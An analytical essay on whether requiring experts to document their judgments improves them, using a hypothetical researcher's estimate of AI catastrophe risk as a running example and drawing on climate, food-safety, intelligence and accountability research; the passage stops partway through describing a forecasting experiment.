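# The costs of requiring experts to document their judgments

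## What documentation requirements ask of experts

A documentation requirement is a rule that an institution will use or publish an expert's judgment only if it comes with a written account of its basis. Such rules apply to climate scientists, food-safety assessors, intelligence analysts, nuclear engineers and expert witnesses in court. Supporters expect the written account to make judgments checkable. Critics say that, besides taking time, the requirement leads experts to write to protect themselves, fill in forms without thinking, attach numbers that their evidence doesn't support, and leave out what they know but can't explain. The dispute now matters for an especially hard kind of judgment, the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People state such probabilities in public, often calling them p(doom). The question is whether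 requiring people to show their evidence would improve those numbers or mainly change which ones get published.

An expert judgment is an estimate or assessment that rests on a specialist's knowledge because data alone do not settle the question. *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says such judgments are usually needed when data are sparse or don't apply, when the issue is very uncertain, or when it is too complex to model accurately. AI catastrophe arguably meets all three conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that there are no relevant historical data on humans losing control of AI, and that researchers have barely explored how far structured questioning of experts can fill such gaps.

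Work that looks purely statistical also requires judgment. Someone has to choose the model and decide whether data from one country apply to another, as the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) explains in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*. In that paper, EFSA's scientific committee says that expert judgment is "not guesswork or a substitute for evidence" and that experts must document the evidence and expertise they relied on.

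The evidence record is a written account of the sources, assumptions and reasoning behind a particular estimate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, distinguishes assumptions from judgments in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument, while judgments are the conclusions that analysts draw from information, analysis and those assumptions.

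Suppose a machine-learning researcher tells a public inquiry that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and the inquiry asks her to show why. She reached the figure by multiplying three estimates. She thinks it 80% likely that someone will build AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe by then. If someone does, she gives a 25% chance that some of those systems will pursue dangerous goals their developers never intended. If that happens, she gives a 50% chance that no one will stop them. The result is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10. For the 25%, she relied on a survey of AI researchers and a think-tank report. The 50% comes mostly from years of watching safety fixes fail, and she would struggle to explain it much further.

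### Four forms of requirement

The loosest requirement the inquiry could set is a free written rationale, in which the researcher gives her reasons in her own words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, calls its version a traceable account. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines this as a description, in the chapter text, of how the chapter's authors weighed the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. The researcher would write a page or so that sets out her steps, names the survey and the report, and mentions her experience. If the inquiry specified nothing further, she could leave out where the report got its figures, or what would change her mind.

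US federal courts use a fixed template that requires the same items from every paid expert witness. The expert must give a complete statement of her opinions with "the basis and reasons for them", the facts or data she considered, her exhibits and her qualifications. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas quoted this rule in a dispute over one such report. One side had objected that the other side's expert named none of the witnesses or documents behind her statement of facts. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted that a party that fails to make the required disclosure may not use the witness or the information unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless.

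Medical researchers use less demanding templates. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of two kinds of elbow replacement, experts filled in standard forms on their background and interests, reviewed a dossier of evidence and listed anything they thought it lacked. The organizers also recorded each expert's training in making estimates. On a form like this, the AI researcher would have to define "catastrophe", declare any company that pays her and list her sources. She would find it hard to record her years of watching fixes fail under the heading "facts or data considered".

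An even stricter requirement is that experts grade their evidence. IPCC authors grade evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high. Where the combination is good enough, they can also state a level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", or give a probability. For findings with limited evidence and low agreement, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report only those two grades. The AI researcher's estimate very likely falls into this category. If the inquiry copied the IPCC's rules, she would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and leave out her 10% estimate.

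EFSA would let her keep a number. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* includes a scale of probability ranges, each with a verbal label, and assessors may choose a range, combine several, or state an exact figure if they can. The label for her 10% depends on the scale she uses. On EFSA's scale, it falls on the border between "very unlikely" (5–10%) and "unlikely" (10–33%), while on ODNI's it falls within "very unlikely" (5–20%).

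Some experts must also satisfy a reviewer who checks their documentation for compliance. ODNI sets nine tradecraft standards for how analysts should source, argue and write their work, and every US intelligence agency must run a program that evaluates finished products against them. ODNI also runs its own reviews across the agencies and reports the findings to Congress. To satisfy such a reviewer, the researcher would have to mark which of her statements are information and which are assumptions. She would also have to explain what follows if a crucial assumption is wrong, assess other plausible outcomes, name developments that would change her estimate, and say how it differs from anything she has published before. The NRC similarly wants earthquake-hazard studies at nuclear sites to document the process, input data and technical basis completely, partly to give regulators more assurance.

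Institutions often combine these forms. The IPCC asks for both a written account and a grade, and the American court rule sets a template that a judge can enforce. Institutions also adjust the burden to the stakes. In *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach*, EFSA says that all expert judgment should be documented transparently, but it reserves its more formal procedures mainly for judgments likely to be critical to a decision, if time and money allow.

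### The case for records

A critic who sees only the 10% estimate can do little more than agree or disagree. Once the researcher has written down her three steps, the critic can accept the 80% and the 25% but argue that developers would very probably notice the trouble and shut the systems down. If the critic puts the last step at 10% instead of 50%, the total drops to 2%. They still disagree, but now they know that they disagree about shutdown and can look for evidence on that.

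Records also help people notice when an expert has counted the same evidence twice. Suppose the researcher started out thinking the odds of unintended goals were 1 to 12. She doubled those odds because of the survey and doubled them again because of the report, reaching 4 to 12, which is her 25%. If the report took its figure from the same survey, she should have doubled the odds only once, to 2 to 12, or about 14%, and her overall estimate would fall from 10% to just under 6%. Without a list of sources, nobody else could find this mistake, and quite possibly she couldn't either. EFSA tells assessors to check for this kind of dependence every time, because it can have a large effect on the conclusion.

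A reader with the list can also discount weak sources. ODNI asks analysts to describe what affects a source's quality, including its age, possible bias, access to the facts and the chance that someone is using it to deceive. For the survey, this means asking how many of the researchers who received it replied, and whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. A 25% estimate that relies on a survey with a poor response rate deserves less trust than one with better support, but a reader who sees only the number can't tell them apart.

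Experts also need a record of their past judgments to learn from them. One outcome can't show that a 10% estimate was wrong, and 2050 is a long way off, so the intermediate steps are more useful. By 2035 it may be fairly clear whether the 80% was too high or too low, and if the record survives, the researcher and her critics can correct it. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers's review of research on accountability for the intelligence agencies, cites evidence that a single round of feedback can substantially improve calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen.

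*Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* reviewed how health agencies had used experts' estimates of patient survival. In one appraisal, it was unclear what method the experts had used to make their judgments or how their uncertainty had been quantified. Anyone who wants to reuse those estimates has to take them on trust. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* puts transparency first among its principles because a full report lets peers assess the exercise and helps later analysts build on it. It also makes the stronger claim that systematic reporting helps to improve the validity of the judgments themselves. That claim needs experimental support, because a judgment can be easier to check without being more accurate.

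### Four alleged costs

All these benefits assume that the researcher writes down what she really thinks and why. Defensive documentation means writing a record to protect its author from blame instead of informing its reader. Power (2004) describes the pressure behind it in *The Risk Management of Everything*. An auditor's primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong. The secondary risk is what happens to the auditor if they are, and Power argues that professionals of all kinds now spend more and more effort on the secondary risk. In his example, university references for students became so bland that employers began hiring consultants to do the searches instead. Power relies on examples and close observation of the accounting profession and doesn't count how often this happens, but the incentive is clear. Our researcher, worried about headlines in either direction, might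 replace "10%" with "a catastrophic outcome cannot be excluded", which would protect her from blame but tell readers too little to be useful.

Box-ticking means meeting the form of a requirement without doing the thinking it was meant to secure. For example, a researcher filling in a template's section on alternative hypotheses might write two sentences on the last afternoon, long after settling on her estimate. Tetlock and Mellers connect the problem to process accountability, under which superiors evaluate people on how they reached and explained a judgment, rather than on whether it proved accurate, which is outcome accountability. Critics of process accountability fear that it turns into "Potemkin-village facades" of rigor, and that analysts focus on impressing superiors instead of understanding the world. Its defenders answer that judging people by outcomes punishes bad luck and encourages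 them to pad their scores with easy predictions.

A number or grade shows false precision when it looks more exact than its basis allows. The researcher's multiplication, for example, makes three guesses look like a calculation. If she would accept anything from 60% to 90% for the first step, 10% to 40% for the second and 20% to 80% for the third, the total could lie anywhere between about 1% and 29%. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty in this way and mislead people who compare risks across fields. EFSA responds to the general worry by saying that experts can state a range, and should widen it if it feels too exact. This works only if the rule accepts ranges and the reader doesn't reduce them to the midpoint.

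The remaining objection is that documentation requirements exclude tacit judgments, whose grounds the expert cannot fully put into words. The coin toss in the researcher's third step is one example. It may reflect real skill at recognizing a pattern or just her mood, and the inquiry can't tell which from the record. A strict rule gives her reason to drop the judgment or to justify it with a citation that played no part in it.

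### Where a requirement acts

People who argue about whether documentation helps often have different effects in mind. A requirement can affect how the expert thinks, what she writes, how readers take it, and which judgments appear at all.

Her thinking changes if the rule makes her notice something, such as the double-counted survey. Timing can also matter. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member of an author team write down an assessment before the group talks, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. But a change in thinking needn't be an improvement. Knowing that a reviewer is waiting may make a researcher more cautious without making her more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers use the example of analysts deciding which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. Unless an accountability system makes the analysts better at telling which countries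 are building them, it can only trade false alarms for misses or the reverse.

A documentation rule can also change what the researcher writes without changing her opinion. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish what analysts say they think from how they actually think, and accountability can change either one. For example, the researcher might privately hold to 10% but submit "limited evidence, low agreement" because of the rule.

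Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret likelihood words differently depending on how large they think the consequences are, so "very unlikely" may suggest one probability for a late train and another for the end of civilization. Even when a record is good enough to help a careful reader, a hurried minister might read "limited evidence" as "no evidence", or trust a figure more because it came with forty pages of documentation.

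Finally, a requirement can create a selection effect, changing which estimates are published without changing anyone's mind. Imagine ten experts, five who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and five who put it at 20%. Their average is 11%. If a new rule requires evidence, and three of the experts at 20% withdraw because their grounds are mostly tacit, the average falls to about 7%, though all ten believe what they did before. The average would have risen if experts at 2% had withdrawn instead. Rule-makers know that experts can fall silent. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong. Organizers often report individual judgments anonymously so that experts feel free to respond, according to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, and EFSA wants the experts' names and reasoning on record "but not who said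 what".

A single rule can therefore help at some of these points and not at others. The researcher might correct her double-counting and privately lower her estimate from 10% to 6%, but then describe the result so guardedly that the inquiry learns less than it did from her original figure. A colleague with a higher estimate and nothing to cite might decide not to submit one. The published average would fall, but someone comparing only the averages before and after the rule could not tell how much of the drop came from better reasoning.

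## Why a written record can differ from the judgment behind it

People often don't know what their judgments are based on. The researcher who gave the inquiry her 10% estimate may therefore misdescribe her judgment in writing even if she is honest, has plenty of time and doesn't care about press coverage. Her record can be even less accurate if she is busy or worried, or if she works for an organization that mainly needs a form on file.

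### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The best-known account of such knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", and his earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the argument in detail. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but can't say how, and she may even hold an entirely wrong theory of it without falling off. In Polanyi's terms, she has focal awareness of the ride, which she is attending to, and only subsidiary awareness of the small muscular movements she relies on. She knows those movements through what they contribute to the ride.

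Recognizing a face is similar. Polanyi mentions that the British police used a file of 550 facial features to build up a likeness from a witness's memory, and that even a genuine photograph may not be enough to identify someone. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognized him only in a film of him walking. Similarly, a medical student who has memorized the symptoms of a disease still has to learn to spot them in a patient.

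Polanyi's theory implies that a written record of a judgment will leave something out. More worryingly, it also implies that writing the record could damage the judgment, because attending to the parts of a skill interferes with using it, as when a batter looks at the bat and misses the ball. But Polanyi also says that examining the features of a face separately can deepen our understanding of it if we then put them back together. So we would need experiments, not just the theory, to find out whether an hour of writing down reasons would make the researcher's estimate better or worse.

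Experts can also give the wrong reasons in good faith. Polanyi describes an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to expect a shock at the right syllables, but they picked the wrong ones when asked to identify them.

Suppose one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, another is asked the same about $30,000, and both then estimate the average price. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by around $35,000, yet people confidently deny that the first question affected them. Similarly, if the researcher read a colleague's 10% estimate the week before she made her own, it may have pulled hers toward it. She wouldn't list it as a source because she wouldn't know it had influenced her.

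"I can't explain it" can also mean several things. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, and *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers of that book, explains why the differences matter. Relational tacit knowledge goes unwritten for ordinary reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or not realizing what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on a shared understanding among people. Collins thinks people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but that they can't do so with the third "as far as we can foresee".

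Much of the knowledge behind the researcher's 50% is probably relational. She knows which fixes failed and how long it took anyone to notice, and she may know about an incident that a former employer won't let her discuss. A good interviewer could get her to explain most of this, but not the confidential incident. She picked up her sense of which failures are serious from colleagues over the years, so it is closer to collective knowledge. Collins points out that the different kinds of knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. Her report that she can't explain the number is therefore weak evidence that nobody could.

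A written record can leave out cues that experts use but can't readily describe. Kahneman and Klein recount how nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that some infants were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers then took them through specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later work confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training program. If a hospital had only asked the nurses to write down the basis for their judgments, they would probably have written very little, and the hospital might have concluded that they had no basis.

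### When an unexplained judgment deserves trust

The interviews worked because infants who are about to become very ill do show early signs, and the nurses had seen many such infants and learned soon afterwards which of them were infected. Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition needs both an environment regular enough to provide valid cues and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people who use it well, such as fire commanders who can often sense that a building is about to collapse.

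Long-term political forecasters fail the first condition. In Philip Tetlock's long study of their predictions, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large-scale history is too complex to forecast and that such predictions have close to "zero validity".

Experience can even make intuition worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. He had plenty of practice, and his feedback looked excellent because he was infecting the patients himself.

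Forecasts of AI catastrophe fail both conditions at least as badly as political forecasts do. Nobody has seen such a catastrophe, so nobody has learned which signs precede one, and an expert who gives the wrong probability gets no correction. It therefore seems hard to argue that tacit judgments about catastrophe should be exempt from a documentation requirement. The researcher's confidence doesn't justify an exemption either. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, not how good it is, so evidence that is both flimsy and redundant tends to produce overconfidence. A survey counted twice is evidence of this sort.

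A defender of tacit judgment could answer that people do get to practice some of the judgments that go into an estimate of catastrophe. The researcher has watched many safety fixes. If she usually found out within weeks whether they had worked, her feeling that the next one will fail may deserve as much trust as a nurse's feeling about an infant.

Kahneman and Klein would probably accept that, but they would ask how far the skill extends. They think expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced. The researcher may similarly be good at predicting whether a fix will fail its test but not whether anyone will stop a dangerous system, because that depends on how companies and governments would behave in an emergency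 she has never seen. Her experience supports part of the 50%, but she would have to say which part.

The defender can also point out that the same objection applies to documented estimates, because forty pages of citations won't supply regularities that don't exist. This seems right, but a written version of a judgment can be more accurate than the original. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out a formula for each clinician that imitated their judgments, then tested the formulas and the clinicians on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula, unlike a person, gives the same answer for the same profile every time.

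But Goldberg had 861 patients with independent diagnoses, and he derived his formulas from the clinicians' decisions, not from their stated reasons. There is no comparable set of past AI catastrophes. A written record might help people catch the researcher's double-counted survey, but it wouldn't give her the kind of evidence Goldberg had.

Some tacit judgments are useful even though they aren't probabilities. Kahneman and Klein agree that real experts can often recognize when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. If an engineer says a test result looks wrong but can't say why, her colleagues still have a reason to run the test again. A rule that suppressed such warnings because they lacked citations would do harm, even if the same engineer's unexplained estimate of extinction risk deserved little weight.

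According to Kahneman and Klein, the safe way to assess a judgment is to look at how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn it. An expert can write down both even when she can't name her cues. The researcher might say that she based her 50% on about 40 fixes she followed over six years, that she usually learned the result within a month, and that none of them involved a system able to resist being shut down. The inquiry would learn quite a lot from this about how far to trust her, and she wouldn't have to invent any reasons.

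### Rewarding the part that reviewers can see

So far the researcher has been trying to write a faithful record, but she may also have reasons to put her effort elsewhere. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses schoolteachers to illustrate economists' standard model of this problem. Teachers who are paid according to their students' test scores may spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching writing, which are harder to measure. The paper mentions a teacher in South Carolina who went further in 1989 and gave students the answers.

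In the model, a worker divides her effort between tasks and an employer decides how strongly to reward the results he can observe. Suppose the researcher divides her effort between preparing the record, which the inquiry can see, and thinking about the problem, which it can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward for the visible task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the inquiry of a little more work on the record, and B₂ is the value of a little more thinking. The C terms describe how the personal burden of each kind of effort rises. Their ratio is how much thinking each additional unit of work on the record displaces. The full formula divides this expression by a term that grows with the researcher's dislike of risk and the noise in the inquiry's measurements, which only makes the reward or penalty smaller.

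Suppose another hour spent on the record is worth 3 points to the inquiry and another hour of thinking is worth 5. If each hour on the record takes away 0.4 hours of thinking, the net gain is 3 − 5 × 0.4 = 1, and the inquiry should encourage longer records. If it takes away 0.8 hours, the result is 3 − 5 × 0.8 = −1, and the inquiry should discourage them, even though the records are useful in themselves. But writing might also make thinking easier. If each hour on the record leads the researcher to think for another 0.2 hours, the gain rises to 3 + 5 × 0.2 = 4.

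Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, with a home contractor as their example. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and without care the job is worth nothing. If an hour spent on speed is as tiring as an hour spent on care, any bonus for speed draws all of the contractor's effort away from care, so the best contract is a flat fee. This result assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus, an assumption that seems fair for most experts.

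The model shows that a documentation requirement could backfire, but not that it usually does. The result depends on whether writing competes with thinking for the researcher's effort, and writing out reasons is partly a way of thinking. A requirement also usually sets a threshold rather than a reward that keeps growing, so the researcher gains nothing by improving her record once the reviewer has accepted it. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from settings such as electronics sales forces and fast-food chains, not expert panels.

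They suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. The inquiry's own staff could interview the researcher and draft the record, much as the researchers did with the nurses, then ask her to correct it. That would leave her more time to think, but if she is tired, she might sign a tidy draft that doesn't quite match what she believes.

### Writing for protection

Experts may also shape a record to protect themselves. The nearest large body of evidence is about managers' decisions, not what they write. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, define a defensive decision as one in which a manager knowingly chooses a personally safer option over the one that is best for the organization. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average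 was 2.5. About 80% of the managers reported at least one, and 17% reported five or more.

These are self-reports, and the sample isn't random. Managers passed the invitation down the hierarchy, and the researchers estimate that only about 1,500 to 2,700 of the organization's roughly 20,000 managers received it. Artinger and colleagues think the behavior is more common than the survey found, since people tend to underreport it and managers with something to hide may not have forwarded the survey. But managers fed up with the culture may have been especially keen to answer.

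Managers whose teams treated failure as something to learn from reported fewer defensive decisions (correlation −0.31). This correlation doesn't establish causation, but a later experiment provides some evidence. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers and found that defensive decisions increased only when people felt unsafe admitting mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic.

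Documents can protect managers from blame for decisions they have already made. Artinger and colleagues open their 2018 paper with managers who have made up their minds but hire a consulting firm so that they will have someone to blame. In *instinct can beat analytical thinking*, an interview reposted by Marcellus, Gerd Gigerenzer, the psychologist who co-wrote both studies, says that about half of all decisions at the large companies he has worked with are gut decisions in the end. That figure is his impression, not a count. He says the manager then asks an employee to spend two weeks finding facts to support the decision, or pays consultants for a 200-page document. Such a document could satisfy a documentation requirement, with every source real and every section complete, even though nothing in it influenced the decision.

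Institutions may still have reason to ask for records. Artinger and colleagues recommend rewarding managers for the quality of their process and not for outcomes, which managers can't control, and this is close to an argument for documentation. If the researcher's estimate later looks foolish, a record showing that it was reasonable at the time could save her reputation. Knowing this might make her more candid, depending on what she expects her readers to do with the record. Lawsuits may matter less than one would think. Most managers didn't see legal consequences as an important cause, and of the examples they gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict and 19% about giving in to pressure from superiors, so the researcher might worry more about her colleagues than about a court.

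What the researcher writes also depends on whether she knows what the reviewers want to hear. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that in most laboratory studies of process accountability, participants don't know which methods their evaluators favor. They have to prepare for any objection, so they think in a more balanced way. An expert in an organization with well-known norms can skip this preparation and write whatever usually passes. If the researcher has heard that the inquiry's chair respects surveys and dislikes appeals to experience, she might expand the part about the survey and cut the part about failed fixes, although the fixes influenced her estimate more.

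Patil and colleagues offer this as a reason to doubt the laboratory results, but do not claim to have measured it. They also suggest that small changes in wording can affect how an expert responds. She might answer more openly if asked to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" than if told to defend her views.

### Procedures that drift away from the work

An organization's records can fail to reflect its judgments even if none of its staff is trying to hide anything. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organizations adopt many formal structures because society expects a proper organization to have them. This brings legitimacy and resources, and improves the organization's chances of survival. But the structures may not suit the work, so organizations let their work diverge from the structures, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

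A government agency might introduce an evidence form for AI risk estimates because the legislature expects one. Its analysts might go on reaching their estimates in meetings, while a junior colleague fills in the forms on Friday. The forms would be accurate as far as they go, and the agency could show the legislature a complete set. A badly designed form couldn't spoil the analysts' thinking under this arrangement, but readers would learn little about how the analysts reached their estimates.

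Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes this kind of decoupling in auditing and also the opposite failure, in which the checks reach so deeply into an organization that they change its work. Decoupling would leave an agency with too many forms and unchanged judgments. Under the opposite failure, analysts might stop asking about risks for which they have nothing to cite, and their judgments would match the forms because the forms had narrowed what they think about. An outsider who saw only the finished records might not be able to tell which failure had occurred. Knowing when the analysts wrote each record would help, since a record written after the estimate can't have influenced it.

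Neither theory shows how common these failures are. Meyer and Rowan's argument is mainly about why organizations adopt procedures. A procedure that an organization adopts for appearances can still work, just as a seat belt still protects someone who wears it only to avoid a fine.

### Who still publishes

Besides changing what an expert writes or thinks, a burdensome requirement can affect whether she publishes anything. In the earlier example, five experts say 2% and five say 20%, for a mean of 11%. Suppose some experts on each side decide that the record isn't worth the trouble, so four of the five at 2% publish but only one of the five at 20% does. The published mean is then (4 × 2 + 1 × 20) / 5 = 5.6%. The risk appears to have roughly halved, though nobody changed their mind. The published estimates also look much more like a consensus, with four experts at 2% and one outlier.

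If only one of the experts at 2% publishes and four of those at 20% do, the mean published estimate rises from 11% to (1 × 2 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 16.4%. If the same number drop out on each side, the mean stays at 11%, even if half of all the experts drop out. In general, the shift in the mean equals the covariance between experts' estimates and their chances of publishing, divided by the average chance of publishing.

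Requiring experts to document their judgments could raise or lower the mean estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. An expert with a low estimate can easily document that no such catastrophe has ever happened, while one with a high estimate may be relying on a chain of argument and a feel for how the technology behaves, which are harder to document. That would lower the mean. But experts who think the risk is high have more reason to spend a month writing about it than a skeptic who puts it at 2%, and that would raise the mean.

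If the missing estimates were the worse ones, selection may make the published set more accurate than the full one. To see when this happens, we can define the "true risk" as the figure someone with all the relevant evidence would give.

| Who publishes | Published mean | Closer to the true risk than 11% if that risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 2%, one at 20% | 5.6% | below 8.3% |
| One at 2%, four at 20% | 16.4% | above 13.7% |

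Both patterns make the average less accurate if the true risk is between 8.3% and 13.7%. Each of these cutoffs is halfway between 11% and one of the published means.

Dropping the worse estimates doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate. Suppose the true risk is 10% and the first group publishes. The published estimates average 5.6%, which is 4.4 points too low, and the five missing ones average 16.4%, which is 6.4 points too high. The average of all the estimates is 11%, only one point too high, because the two groups' errors largely cancel out. When errors cancel like this, dropping the worse estimates improves the average only if their errors are large enough to outweigh the benefit of the cancellation.

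A documentation requirement removes the worse estimates only if the experts who can document their judgments also have better judgment. A strict rule would have excluded correct judgments by the neonatal nurses. In fields without valid cues, there is less reason to expect experts who can't document their judgments to be right, but also little reason to expect it of those who can.

Selection can even happen inside a single estimate. If the inquiry rejected the researcher's 50% because she couldn't support it, she might publish only her first two steps, which give a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% chance that someone will build AI systems with dangerous goals. A reader who mistook this for her estimate of catastrophe would think she had doubled it, when she had only left out the step she found hardest to explain.

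## Controlled experiments on explaining and recording judgments

Researchers can tell a randomly chosen group of people that they will have to explain their judgments, then check whether those judgments turn out better than other people's. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with students, and accounting researchers have run similar ones with working auditors. Most of the psychologists were testing the effect of accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone, rather than the effect of written records. Either can occur without the other. The AI researcher might think harder because she expects the inquiry to question her, even if she writes nothing down, or she might write forty pages that she expects nobody to read.

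### When expecting to explain a judgment helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the existing experiments to find out when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about how people reached their judgments and has a legitimate reason to ask.

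*Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation, reviews this research, adds new experiments, and describes the theory behind these conditions. People want approval from whoever will judge them, but they would rather not think harder than they need to. Agreeing with the audience satisfies both wishes, but people can do that only if they know its views. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they will probably put the effort into defending it.

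People who judge a legal case tend to give too much weight to the evidence they read first. In one of Tetlock's early experiments, telling people that they would have to justify their verdict reduced this bias, but only if they learned this before reading the evidence.

By this standard, the inquiry asked the researcher for her reasons too late. She had already given her figure of 10% and had a number to defend. If the inquiry had announced the requirement before she began her analysis, she might have thought more carefully, with no extra paperwork.

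Some evidence that accountability can backfire is weaker than it once seemed. In a well-known experiment, people who had to answer for their results put more money into a failing project than people who had to answer for their reasoning. Sluga notes that a later team failed to replicate this finding.

Researchers also summarize the field differently. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US federal managers, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that the ones that do need careful design. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, found many desirable effects. Both could be right, because the literature probably contains more of the helpful kind of accountability than workplaces do. After 1999, many experimenters deliberately used the kind that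 Lerner and Tetlock had recommended.

The research also includes few workplace studies. About 83% of psychological studies of accountability and judgment took place in laboratories, and 73% used students. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) notes that although people commonly recommend accountability as a remedy for discrimination, nobody had run a field experiment testing whether it works in workplaces.

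The few experiments with professionals have had conflicting results. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, reports one in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. The results suggest that accountability can help regulators remember the information accurately and avoid giving too much weight to whatever they read last. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff at several advertising agencies who, unlike most laboratory subjects, knew whom they had to please. It found that in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability sometimes led them to emphasize the information that their most important colleagues and clients would find acceptable, instead of the most accurate information.

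Sluga's dissertation includes an experiment with 42 loan officers at a commercial bank. Each officer looked at 30 pairs of fictional companies and picked the better candidate for a loan, while a device tracked their eye movements. The researcher told half of them to decide as if they would have to defend their choices to the bank's credit committee, and warned them that they would have to explain their reasoning. The researcher told the others that nobody would evaluate their decisions. The accountable officers may have looked at slightly more of the information, but the sample was too small to support a clear conclusion. The committee was also imaginary, and loan officers who routinely justify their decisions at work may do so in their heads even when told that nobody will evaluate them.

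### Grading forecasters on their reasoning

The experiment closest to the inquiry's situation lasted ten months, in 2014 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock helped lead, ran it as part of a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The 1,850 participants could make forecasts on up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could explain their forecasts in writing and update each forecast until its question closed.

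All participants first took a 90-minute course on good forecasting practice, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened. The team then randomly assigned them to be graded on accuracy (outcome accountability), on how they reached and explained their forecasts (process accountability), or on an equal mix of both.

The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, her score is

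(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

The second term is for the 25% chance she gave to the event not happening. If it doesn't happen, she scores 1.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

Grading the process was harder. The team looked through three earlier seasons of the tournament for habits that went along with accuracy, and based half of the process grade on four of them:

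- how many forecasts a person made per question
- how many hyperlinks she put in each written explanation
- how often she clicked on news stories on the site
- how many explanations she submitted for rating

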